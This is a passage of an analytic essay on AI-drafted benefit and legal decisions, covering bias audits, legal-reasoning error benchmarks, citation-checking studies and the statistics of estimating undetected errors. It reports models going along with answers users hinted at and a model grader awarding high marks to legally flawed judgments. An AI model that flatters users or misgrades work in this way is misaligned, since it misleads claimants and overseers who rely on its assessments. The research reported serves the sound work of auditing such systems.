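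Pasquale discusses a warning about Nevada, where a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the appeal referee's. The warning appears to concern disputed facts and the credibility of witnesses, on which American courts have tended to defer to agencies. If a referee spends five minutes on an AI draft that weighs the evidence badly and then signs it, the court may have to defer to it as much as to a ruling that took three hours.

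One common reason to defer to the first decision-maker is that they saw the evidence first-hand. A referee who listened to a witness may well judge that witness better than a court with only a transcript. But if a model weighed the testimony from the transcript, it had no such advantage.

The Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* suggests a better argument for the claimant. A minister had to consider submissions about a proposed bridge at Hindmarsh Island, including First Nations women's reasons for regarding the land as sacred, but relied on a summary of some of them. The court held that the law required the minister to consider the submissions personally. Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary" could not be enough, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the submissions.

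In the same passage, Kiefel let the minister give the submissions whatever weight seemed appropriate. The woman would therefore have a stronger case if she could show that the caseworker never read her treatment records than if she argued that the caseworker undervalued them. *Tickner* depended on the wording of a particular Australian statute, so it would not automatically apply to a benefits office. Pasquale also acknowledges that it can be very difficult to establish afterwards whether an official really considered someone's arguments. A log showing that nobody opened the medical file would help to prove that the caseworker didn't read it.

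### What would expose misweighting

Paired tests are easier to run on models than on people, since a caseworker who received the same file twice with one word changed would probably notice. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that nobody can observe how a real patient would have fared if only their sex had been different, but researchers can give a language model both versions of the patient.

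A department could run such a test on its own system as follows:

1. Take a sample of past cases and make a copy of each with one detail changed.
2. Run both versions through the model, with the instructions that the office normally uses.
3. Count the pairs in which only the original succeeds and the pairs in which only the copy succeeds.
4. Run some unchanged cases twice, to see how often the outcome changes by chance.

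Suppose the test covers 1,000 pairs and the changed detail is the claimant's sex. Only the man succeeds in 60 pairs and only the woman in 23, a gap of (60 − 23) / 1,000, or 3.7 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, calculates how often chance would split the 83 mismatched pairs at least this unevenly. Here, that is less than once in 1,000 tries. With only 100 pairs, a similar split would be about 6 to 2, and chance would produce one at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

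If a different system produced 40 mismatched pairs in each direction, the gap would be zero even though 80 of the 1,000 cases had two different outcomes. Priest therefore recommends reporting the gap between groups separately from the instability of individual decisions. Reducing one may not reduce the other. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in a standard style, GPT-4o-mini's gap between education levels shrank by 94 percent, but individual decisions became no more stable.

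A test's design can also mislead. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no reliable racial or sex difference, and traced the one apparent pattern to a single name. It recommends using several names for each group and testing each version of a system separately. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so test cases should look like ordinary ones. They also found that the advantage a candidate gained from appearing first in a list was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

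These tests are most conclusive when the changed detail, such as the claimant's sex, should have no weight. For the telephone assessment, a department could delete the call from 1,000 files and count how many refusals became awards. This would measure the call's influence, but doctors and tribunal members would still have to decide how much influence it should have.

The department is best placed to run the tests, because it has the files, the model and the instructions. Outside researchers can run them if they get access, as Rickman did with the London records. Rickman has published the code for others to use. The woman could paste two versions of her case into a public chatbot, but she would be testing a different system. An advice charity could collect hundreds of refusals in a table, which might reveal a pattern that none of its clients could see alone.

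Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After SFFA*, considers plaintiffs the best people to keep defendants honest in American discrimination law, provided they can get the testing data. A tribunal could apply the same idea to a single claim by ordering the department to run the woman's case 100 times with the telephone assessment and 100 times without it. If the model recommended refusal 95 times with the assessment and 10 times without it, she would have strong evidence that the ten-minute call had decided the draft. The test would depend on good records, and the department could still argue that the caseworker who signed the letter had weighed the evidence independently.

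## Legal reasoning that is plausible and wrong

A refusal based on the wrong legal test is usually easier to overturn than one that gives too much weight to a telephone call, if someone notices the mistake. But noticing it requires knowing the law, and affected people often rely mainly on the letter that contains the error to tell them what the law is.

### Five steps, and an error at each

German law students learn to write out legal reasoning in a fixed order: state the rule, define its terms, match the facts to each term, and give the result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and tests how well language models can follow it. Before these four steps, the drafter must find the right rule. A drafter who picks the wrong one can carry out all four steps perfectly and still reach the wrong answer.

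Small error rates also add up over several steps. If errors are independent, a drafter who gets each of five steps right 95 percent of the time will get all five right only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

The benefit case could go wrong at any of the steps. The rules in these examples are invented.

1. **Find the rule.** In April the government relaxed the walking test, so that it covers anyone who cannot walk 200 metres instead of 50. The woman applied in May and can walk about 100. The department quotes the repealed 50-metre version word for word and refuses her claim. If she searches for the quotation online, she will find it on an old official page and think it is correct.
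2. **State the rule.** People must claim within three months of an injury, unless they were in hospital. The letter gives the time limit without the exception. The woman knows that she spent five weeks in hospital, but she doesn't know that it matters.
3. **Interpret its terms.** The benefit covers people who cannot "prepare a meal". The department counts reheating a ready meal as preparing one, and cites a real tribunal ruling about the phrase. In that ruling, the tribunal held that the phrase means cooking with fresh ingredients.
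4. **Apply it to the facts.** The woman wins the benefit, and two years later the department stops it. By law, the department has to show that her condition has improved. Instead it writes, "You have not shown that your condition still limits you." This reverses the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.
5. **Conclude.** The department accepts that she meets two of the three conditions, and refuses because she does not meet the third. The regulation joins the conditions with "or", so one was enough.

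The table gives a rough judgment of who would notice each error. The claimant has only her letter, while the specialist is a welfare lawyer who has the letter and can question the claimant.

| Error | Claimant | Specialist | Appeal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repealed version | Very unlikely | Almost at once | Yes, if it checks the date |
| Missed exception | Unlikely | Yes, once she mentions the hospital | Yes, if the hospital stay is in the evidence |
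| Misread term with a misgrounded citation | May find it unfair | Yes, if they know or read the ruling | Yes, if it reads the ruling |
| Reversed burden of proof | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| "Or" treated as "and" | Possibly, if the letter quotes the rule | Yes | Yes |

The reversed burden of proof, for example, sounds normal to a claimant who has spent months proving things to the department. She will not be surprised to read that she has failed to prove something else. A lawyer who mostly handles divorces might also miss the repealed version, since the specialist's advantage is knowing these particular rules.

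An appeal court has the expertise to recognise all five errors, but it sees only the cases people bring and may consider only the points they raise. A tribunal that hears the claim afresh is more helpful, because it can apply the current walking test even if the woman did not know the test had changed.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

To expose the third error, someone has to read the ruling about meals and compare what the tribunal held with what the department claims.

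Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether language models can make this comparison in *When Citations Mislead?*. American lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in brackets, such as "(holding that the threat was a bail-qualifying offense)". Demir and Canbaz used a model to write such notes about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, then to distort them. Of the resulting 3,396 claims, a quarter matched the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter added something not in it. They then gave seven models each claim with the full text of the decision.

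On average, the models accepted as supported 4.3 percent of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4 percent of the claims with no basis in it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted less than 4 percent of either kind. The weakest, Llama 3.3, accepted nearly half of the claims with no basis in the decision.

The models did best when a condition had changed, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", and classified 97 percent of such claims correctly. The figure was 86 percent for claims that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge or the reverse, and only 72 percent for claims that mentioned a relevant precedent the decision never cites.

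Some of these mistakes are harmless. One decision upheld a conviction under a numbered section of the traffic law, and the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. Demir and Canbaz count this as unsupported because the description is not in the decision, but a practising lawyer would probably accept it. The models accepted the claim because it was correct as a general statement of law. This is more worrying, because a model that does so could also approve a citation to a case in which the court never addressed the point.

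These figures measure how well models check citations, not how often drafts contain bad ones. A person without legal training would have to read an entire judgment to check one citation, and might still confuse the majority opinion with the dissent.

### How often models get the law wrong

The available tests show which mistakes models are prone to and how much the models differ. Because the tests use exams, prepared statements and simulated rulings, they do not show how many real decisions contain an error of law.

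The newest results are the most encouraging. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, by having them write rulings in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. In each case, one side's arguments contained a planted false procedural fact, such as a misstatement of what the lower court had decided, but the models could consult the correct record. Only 2.9 percent of the rulings repeated the false fact as true.

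A model could resolve that error by looking something up. The same models did much worse at a task that required more judgment, writing reports on evidence to British parliamentary inquiries. Xie and colleagues tracked witness claims that each came with two limitations, such as a small sample. Depending on the model, between 20 and 65 percent of the claims included in a report appeared without either limitation.

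*BenGER*, from May 2026, tests legal reasoning more directly. Twelve AI systems wrote full solutions to 581 published German law exam cases, and another model graded them by German examiners' criteria. The three best systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed between 76 and 83 percent of the exams. The weakest passed 4 percent. On 531 short yes-or-no questions, the systems' accuracy ranged from 69 to 83 percent, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 52 percent.

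Nagl and colleagues found two common failures. The leading commercial systems sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words without properly connecting the rule to the facts. Systems that anyone can download were more likely to write a well-organised argument from the wrong rule, the same mistake as refusing the woman under the repealed walking test. Less often, a system gave sound reasoning followed by the opposite result, or reached the right result through bad reasoning.

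People also fail these exams. On 15 further cases written for the project, human participants, most of them law students, passed 52 percent of the time without AI, while the three leading systems passed at least 93 percent of the time. An office that replaced a tired or poorly trained drafter with a good model might well make fewer legal errors.

The scores are approximate. Three people graded a sample of the answers without knowing who had written them, and their highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 24 points out of 100. The models may also have been trained on the published exams. On the other hand, the systems had no access to legal databases, which a real office could provide.

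*TriBench-Ko*, also from May 2026, includes statements that misapply a statute, for example by using a criminal provision in a civil dispute. GPT-5.4 scored 0.822 out of 1 at judging such statements, noticeably below its score on invented material. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 scored 0.729, and the other 11 models scored below 0.7. The models judged someone else's statements, so the scores don't show how often they would make the same error in a draft.

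Earlier models did considerably worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment, and the pass mark was 50 points out of 100. GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude 4 Sonnet got 30, and Bielik, a small Polish model, got 8. None of them got any points for their use of legal provisions. Overall, Karp and colleagues put the models' factual correctness at 72 percent and their legal reasoning at under 40 percent. The examiners knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have affected their marking.

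Research tools sold to lawyers were not reliable either. Williams cites a study by Magesh and colleagues, first released in 2024, in which these tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries.

The Polish and German exams cover different law and use different marking, so the difference between their results doesn't give a rate of improvement. The results still show fairly clearly that models have improved, and stronger ones have appeared since the German test. The best current systems probably make errors of law less often than any of these exam results suggest. But a benefits office might use a weaker model because it is cheaper or can run on the office's own computers, and the gap between models in the German exams was very large.

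### Fluent judgments and lay readers

How often a model makes errors is separate from how easily readers can see them. Among the Polish judgments, Bielik's had no proper heading, named no parties correctly and barely used legal terms, so almost any reader would have been suspicious. GPT-4.1 scored far higher, but its judgment was far more likely to deceive readers because it looked professional while addressing a legal problem that the case did not contain. The examiners commented on GPT-4.1 that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Even they at first had the impression that the judgments were legally valid, and they found the errors by reading closely and knowing the statute.

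Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can assess the quality of AI-written legal text. The nearest evidence comes from *Objection Overruled!*, in which Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with a total of 288 people in the UK. They showed participants answers to legal questions about traffic, planning and property. A lawyer wrote some of the answers and a language model wrote the rest.

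Participants were significantly more willing to act on advice from the model when they did not know who had written it. A second experiment with new participants found the same. In a third, participants identified which answers came from the model at a rate better than chance, so the preference probably does not arise because the two kinds of text look alike.

One of the printed examples shows why willingness to act on an answer is a poor guide to its quality. In it, a neighbour seems about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer's answer begins with the general rule that demolition needs planning permission. The model's answer begins with a section it describes as applying to conservation areas, although nothing in the question places the house in one. A reader who does not know the statute will see a specific section number in both answers, and may find the model's more impressive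 because it mentions an offence.

Schneiders and colleagues did not ask participants to find mistakes, and they studied advice rather than decisions. Someone who has just lost her income will read the department's reasons with more suspicion than a volunteer reads advice about a stranger's neighbour. But the woman could not work out from suspicion alone that the walking test changed in April.

### Asking another AI to check the decision

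A strong objection to all of this is that the claimant no longer has to read the letter alone. She can upload a photo of it and her medical records to a chatbot and ask whether the department has made a mistake. The chatbot costs little or nothing, can look up the current regulations, and may well have outperformed most law students on an exam. If a specialist would notice the repealed rule and the reversed burden of proof, a model with a specialist's knowledge could detect them for anyone with a phone. The claimant's column in the table would then look much more like the specialist's, and affected people could check AI-drafted decisions far better than they ever checked human ones.

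Much of the evidence supports this. The misreading of "most days" as "every day" in the woman's earlier letter closely resembles the altered conditions that models spotted 97 percent of the time in the New York test. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) planted errors in excerpts from American legal briefs and gave models a search tool and up to 30 steps to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors overall and 83.2 percent of those that misrepresented what a real case held. The checks also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes in briefs that lawyers filed before 2022.

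AI can also help people build a legal argument. In the German study, participants who could use any language model passed 88 percent of the cases, compared with 52 percent for those working without one. But most participants had some legal training, and the cases were exam problems. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot helps an ordinary claimant find what is wrong with a real refusal.

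#### What the chatbot cannot look up

A model can detect a repealed rule from the letter and the public regulations. It can detect the missed exception only with the woman's help, because the letter doesn't mention the hospital stay, and she might not mention it unless asked. The model can read the caseworker's summary only if the department discloses it, and even then it is likely to overlook omissions.

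Public legal sources have gaps too. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, which returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations in their test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of these as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. CourtListener also doesn't show whether later courts have overruled a decision, so a model that relies on it could approve a citation to an overruled case. Lawyers pay for databases with this information, but people who represent themselves usually can't afford them. The problem is smaller in Canada, where a free database covers nearly all court judgments since 2001.

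False alarms are a larger problem than the high detection rate suggests. About three in five of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained no planted error. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, flagged passages correctly 76.1 percent of the time but found only 62.8 percent of the errors. Half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error. Errors are probably rarer in real decisions, in which case a larger share of the flags would be false. A lawyer can discard the false flags, but the woman turned to the chatbot because she can't tell which legal reasoning is wrong.

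The way a claimant words her question could make a wrong answer more likely. In *TriBench-Ko*, some instructions hinted at the answer the user wanted, and the models tended to go along with it. They averaged 0.645 out of 1 on these items, although GPT-5.4 did better, at 0.830. A claimant who types "Explain why this refusal is unlawful" has given a strong hint. She would learn more by asking for the best case on each side.

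#### Errors that two models share

A second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis, and asked it to grade the three Polish judgments. It gave them 85, 88 and 90 points, including 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions in each case. The human examiners had awarded none of those 30 points to any of the judgments. A claimant who used GPT-4o to check a decision like these would have been wrongly told that the law in it was excellent.

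GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer graders are much better. On average, the one in *BenGER* gave almost exactly the same marks as the human reviewers. But its marks matched theirs less closely for AI-written answers (a correlation of 0.64) than for human-written ones (0.76). A stricter test of whether an AI grader could replace a human reviewer showed a similar drop for all six graders tried. The comparison included only 15 AI-written answers, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI may be less reliable at checking AI-drafted decisions than human-drafted ones.

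The New York test gives a more direct estimate of how much errors overlap. If the seven models had made mistakes independently, at the rates measured for each, three or more would have been wrong on about 50 of the 3,396 claims, and there would almost certainly have been no claim on which all seven were wrong. In fact, at least three were wrong on 290 claims, and all seven were wrong on eight. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because some claims are harder than others.

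Even so, more than 90 percent of the claims misled at most two models. Demir and Canbaz reasonably conclude that taking a majority vote among several models would remove many errors. A claimant should therefore check her letter with a different model from the one that drafted it, and preferably with several, though she will seldom know which model the department used.

Two models can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same material. If most web pages about the benefit still describe the 50-metre test, both the drafting model and the checking model may treat it as current. The woman can ask the checking model to find the official text and check when it came into force, which would avoid this mistake.

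#### Complaints that take longer to read than to write

A chatbot that finds an error will also offer to write the complaint, which removes one of the main reasons people who recognise an error stay silent. Williams cites a study of 1,600 civil complaints in American federal courts, in which a detection program classed about 1 percent of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18 percent in 2026. Such programs make mistakes, but the increase is too large to dismiss. AI can make an otherwise incoherent filing readable. Some judges report that filings by people without lawyers have become better organised, but they don't think the arguments have improved.

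Length is a common complaint. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, describes a person who asked an employment tribunal to reconsider a ruling and sent it four documents totalling 47 pages. The judge thought AI had written them, and called them long, "highly repetitive" and in places hard to understand. The judge added that a single document in the person's own words would have been easier to follow.

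In another case reported by the Law Gazette, a claimant had apparently used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions. The documents appeared to address the right issues, but her answers in person were vague. The judge felt she was "pursuing a claim she does not understand", and ordered her to pay a deposit and £1,000 towards the other side's costs before going further. If the documents contained a good point, she could not identify it when the judge asked.

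Weak complaints can cancel out the benefit of better detection. In an invented example, an office sends 1,000 refusals, 100 of which contain an error of law, and has time to read 100 ordinary complaints properly. Without AI, 30 people complain and 15 of them are right. The office reads every complaint and finds the 15 errors.

Now everyone uses a chatbot that flags 80 percent of the faulty letters and 20 percent of the sound ones, and everyone with a flagged letter complains. The office receives 260 complaints, of which 80 are right. If it picks 100 at random, it will find about

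100 × 80/260 ≈ 31 errors.

That is twice as many as before, but someone with a good complaint, who used to be certain of a hearing, now has a 38 percent chance of one. If the chatbot's complaints also take twice as long to read, the office reads only 50 and finds about 15 errors, no more than before.

The result depends on the length of the complaints as well as their number, and claimants and offices can control the length. A chatbot could help the woman most by telling her in one sentence that the walking test changed in April and the department used the old one. She can understand that and repeat it at a hearing. If she attaches the current regulation, the official can confirm the error in about a minute.

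A department could encourage complaints like this with a short form that asks for the disputed sentence and the rule or document that contradicts it. The form would also need an open box, because if the caseworker gave too little weight to someone's treatment records, there may be no single sentence to dispute.

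## What the number of caught errors says about quality

A benefits department can count its caught errors each year, meaning the errors in AI-drafted decisions that claimants reported and the department accepted. The count can fall from one year to the next because the decisions improved or because people missed more errors, and some kinds of error are far easier to miss than others.

### How the count can fall while errors rise

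For each kind of error, the number caught is the number of decisions, times the share of decisions that contain the error, times the detection rate. The department's count is the total over all kinds:

caught errors = sum over kinds of (decisions × error rate × detection rate)

A hypothetical office issues 10,000 decisions a year, and no decision contains more than one error. Four percent contain a source-checkable error, such as an invented ruling, and claimants catch half of these. Another 10 percent contain a hidden error, meaning an omission, evidence given the wrong weight or a misapplied rule that the claimant is unlikely to recognise. Claimants catch 2 percent of these.

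(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.5) + (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.02) = 200 + 20 = 220

Errors that can be checked against a source make up 29 percent of the 1,400 actual errors but 91 percent of the errors caught, so the number of caught errors mostly measures how often the office gets its citations and figures wrong.

The office then installs a program that checks citations and figures before a letter goes out, which removes 90 percent of the source-checkable errors. Claimants catch 20 of the remaining 40 and, as before, 20 hidden errors. The number of caught errors falls by 82 percent, but the total number of errors falls by only 26 percent.

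Caseworkers who trust the program might start to read drafts less carefully. Suppose that hidden errors rise to 1,500 as a result.

| | Source-checkable errors | Hidden errors | True total | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 200 + 20 = 220 |
| With the checking program | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| After hidden errors rise | 40 | 1,500 | 1,540 | 20 + 30 = 50 |

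The count is now 77 percent lower than at the start, although the office makes 10 percent more errors.

Multiplying the count by a fixed number does not solve the problem. At the start, the true total was 6.4 times the count. A manager who learned this ratio from a thorough audit and applied it to the final count of 50 would estimate about 320 errors, when there were 1,540.

These rates are invented, but the same result will occur whenever detection rates differ widely and an office mainly fixes the errors that people can see. In this example, one extra source-checkable error adds as much to the count of caught errors as 25 extra hidden errors, so an office that wants a lower count has a strong reason to start by fixing citations.

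### Who appeals, and how often they win

Unlike the number of caught errors, the share of appeals that succeed does not automatically fall when fewer people appeal. But it covers only the refusals that people chose to appeal, which are not a random sample.

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that when both sides in a lawsuit can predict who would win, they usually settle to save the cost of a trial, so judges mostly see the close cases. In their simplest model, plaintiffs win about half of these, whether most of the original claims were strong or weak. The model doesn't fit a benefits department well, because the department doesn't normally bargain with claimants. But claimants still decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and people with strong cases may decide differently from people with weak ones.

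In the United States, Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its private plans, called Medicare Advantage, often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that these insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI helped to produce them.

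Insurers reversed about four in five of the refusals that were appealed, but only 11.5 percent were appealed, so the insurers reversed about 9 percent of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). If every reversal corrected an error and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, then between 9 and 98 percent of all refusals were wrong. The range is this wide because the figures include no information about whether the 88.5 percent that nobody appealed were right.

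Narrowing that range requires examining refusals that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) did this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), drawing a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the eligible files, and doctors judged whether the treatment was necessary where that mattered. From this, HHS OIG estimated that 13 percent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

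In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF. Someone who assumed that all refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones would have overestimated the share of wrong refusals by a factor of about six.

The sample also gives a rough detection rate. Thirteen percent of all refusals conflicted with the coverage rules, and within three months insurers had reversed a little under a quarter of these, or 3 percent of all refusals. Whenever a patient or doctor in the sample appealed such a refusal, the insurer reversed it, so the rest apparently stood because nobody appealed. These estimates rest on few cases. The 13 percent is also open to dispute, because insurers may add their own clinical criteria and Medicare's guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to say whether all of these refusals were improper.

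Success rates are also a poor way to compare kinds of decision. In June 2024, patients appealed 18 percent of refusals to admit them to a skilled nursing facility, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the refusals that were appealed, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* puts the reversal rate that month at 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. Insurers may have been more careless about nursing facilities, or the people who appealed those refusals may have had unusually strong cases. HealthDay reports that the investigators could not tell from the data alone how many refusals of post-hospital care were inappropriate.

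The appeal process also affects the success rate. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest insurers in 2025 reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43 percent on the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two programmes have no such step. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review makes insurers look more closely at the first appeal. If so, part of the higher Medicare Advantage figure reflects better appeals, not the quality of the original decisions.

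Marketplace insurers refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024 for treatment that patients had already received. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of these refusals and that insurers upheld about two-thirds of those appealed. These figures are weak evidence that the refusals were correct, because only 34 percent of people with Marketplace plans in a 2023 KFF survey knew that they could take a dispute to an outside reviewer. The 85 million is also a poor measure of harm, because a claim still counts as refused if the hospital later files a new one and gets paid.

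Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals in 2024. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable at first, because the doctor supplied missing paperwork only on appeal, but many people still had to appeal to get treatment. The 95 percent reversal rate for appealed nursing facility refusals is a very good reason to inspect the ones that nobody appealed.

### What full reviews found in hospitals

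Medical researchers have matched individual complaints with the results of a full review. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984 and compared their medical records with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, and eight of them had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share who had filed was about 1.5 percent.

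Most of the claims in the sample came from other patients, who had either no injury or one that did not meet the reviewers' definition of negligence. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, published by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, reports that the reviewers found no medical injury behind 26 of the 51 claims.

A benefits office that divides its complaints by its estimated errors could misjudge what share of errors people catch, because some complaints may not be about real errors. Localio and colleagues estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims across the state. Dividing the claims by the injuries suggests that 13 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim, but the figure from the matched records was nearly nine times lower. The office therefore has to check whether each complaint is about a real error.

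Even an accepted complaint does not prove that there was an error. In a 1992 study reprinted in the Congressional Record, Mark Taragin and colleagues examined 8,231 closed malpractice cases from a New Jersey insurer. The insurer judged the doctor's care defensible in 62 percent of them. Patients received money in 21 percent of the defensible cases and 91 percent of the indefensible ones. Because defensible cases were common, they accounted for about three in ten payments. Taragin and colleagues thought the insurer had probably misclassified many of these cases, since physicians owned it and could refuse to settle.

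Hospital staff also leave most harm unreported, although they have medical training and are there when it happens. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding adverse events, meaning physical harm that medical care caused or contributed to. They used the records of 795 patients at three leading American hospitals:

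- Reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, searched the records for "triggers" such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote. They investigated each one, and a physician confirmed the result. This found 354 adverse events.
- A standard set of indicators, which software calculates from the codes in hospital records, found 35.
- The hospitals' own reporting systems, which rely on staff to volunteer reports, found 4.

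Staff therefore reported 1 percent of the 393 events, even though the hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety. The true number of events is probably higher than 393, because the reviewers could find only what someone had written down. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl, 2014) used the same kind of record review elsewhere and found that staff had reported 6 percent of events.

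The hospital studies show that detection rates of a few percent, like the one for hidden errors in the invented office, occur in practice. But their percentages can't be applied to benefit letters, because many adverse events are not mistakes and the people reporting have different incentives. A nurse who reports an adverse event may create trouble for a colleague, while a claimant who complains hopes to gain from it.

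### Estimating the errors that nobody reported

The most direct way to find out how many errors an office makes is to review a random sample of its decisions in full, as the inspector general did with the insurers. This is expensive, and the reviewers will miss some errors too. Two calculations can help estimate how many they missed.

#### Two reviewers

Suppose that two reviewers read the same decisions separately. Anna finds 60 errors and Ben finds 50, and 30 errors appear on both lists. Ben found 30 of Anna's 60 errors, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. If his 50 are half of the total, the total is about 100:

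60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together they found 80 different errors (60 + 50 − 30), so there were about 20 that neither found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that Ben is no more likely to find an error because Anna found it. This fails if some errors are easier to find than others. Return to the invented office with 400 source-checkable and 1,000 hidden errors, and suppose that each reviewer independently finds half of the source-checkable errors and 2 percent of the hidden ones. Each finds 220, and about 100 appear on both lists, nearly all of them source-checkable. The estimate is

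220 × 220 / 100 ≈ 480,

about a third of the true 1,400. Calculating each kind separately gives the right answer for the source-checkable errors. For the hidden errors, each reviewer finds about 20 and the expected overlap is less than one. Usually there will be no overlap at all, and the formula will divide by zero.

The calculation leaves out errors that neither reviewer can see. If Anna and Ben read the letters but not the files, they will not find the missing letters from consultants. The estimate would still be 100 whether there were ten of these or ten thousand.

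The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers notice different things. Suppose there are 50 errors about claimants' lives and 50 about the law. Claimants find 80 percent of the errors about their lives and 10 percent of the legal ones, while advisers who see only the letters find 10 percent of the errors about claimants' lives and 80 percent of the legal ones. Each group finds 45 errors, but only 8 are found by both, so the formula gives an estimate of about 250 errors when there are 100. With two language models, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as the New York citation test found.

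#### Planted errors

An office can also plant errors in some drafts, mix those drafts with ordinary ones, and count how many of the planted errors its reviewers find. It must remove the planted errors before sending any letters.

Suppose that reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted false citations and 5 of 50 planted omissions. Their detection rates are 80 percent and 10 percent. In the same drafts they also find 16 real false citations and 4 real omissions. Dividing by the detection rates gives

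16 / 0.8 = 20 false citations

4 / 0.1 = 40 omissions

False citations are four times as common as omissions among the errors found, but half as common after the correction.

The estimate for omissions is very uncertain. Catching 5 out of 50 planted omissions is compatible with a true detection rate of about 3 to 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval), so the 4 real omissions caught could mean there were anywhere from 18 to 120 in total. An office would have to plant several hundred omissions to get a reasonably precise estimate.

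An office also has to measure the detection rate for each kind of error separately. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and tested 12 AI systems that review papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61 percent of all the errors planted in astrophysics papers, but only 18 percent of those that misrepresented a cited work. If it found ten real errors of that kind, an office would estimate a total of 16 using the overall rate, but 55 using the rate for that kind. In machine-learning papers, the same system found about 60 percent of the planted errors that misrepresented a cited work. An office therefore can't use a detection rate from tests on other documents, even for the same reviewer and the same kind of error.

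Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Omissions are especially hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues built their test of AI-drafted medical notes, they tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. This process keeps only omissions that are easy to make cleanly, and real omissions are often messier.

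Misweighting is even harder to test with planted errors, because someone has to know the right answer before planting a wrong one. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested 12 experienced teachers on an AI system's scores for teaching videos, some of which the researchers had changed. When a changed score was compared with a sound one, the teachers had rated the changed score less credible about 77 percent of the time. But the researchers had discarded changes that nobody could verify from the video and changes to scores on which experts had no clear consensus. Those exclusions are sensible in an experiment, but in the benefit case they would rule out the dispute about the telephone assessment.

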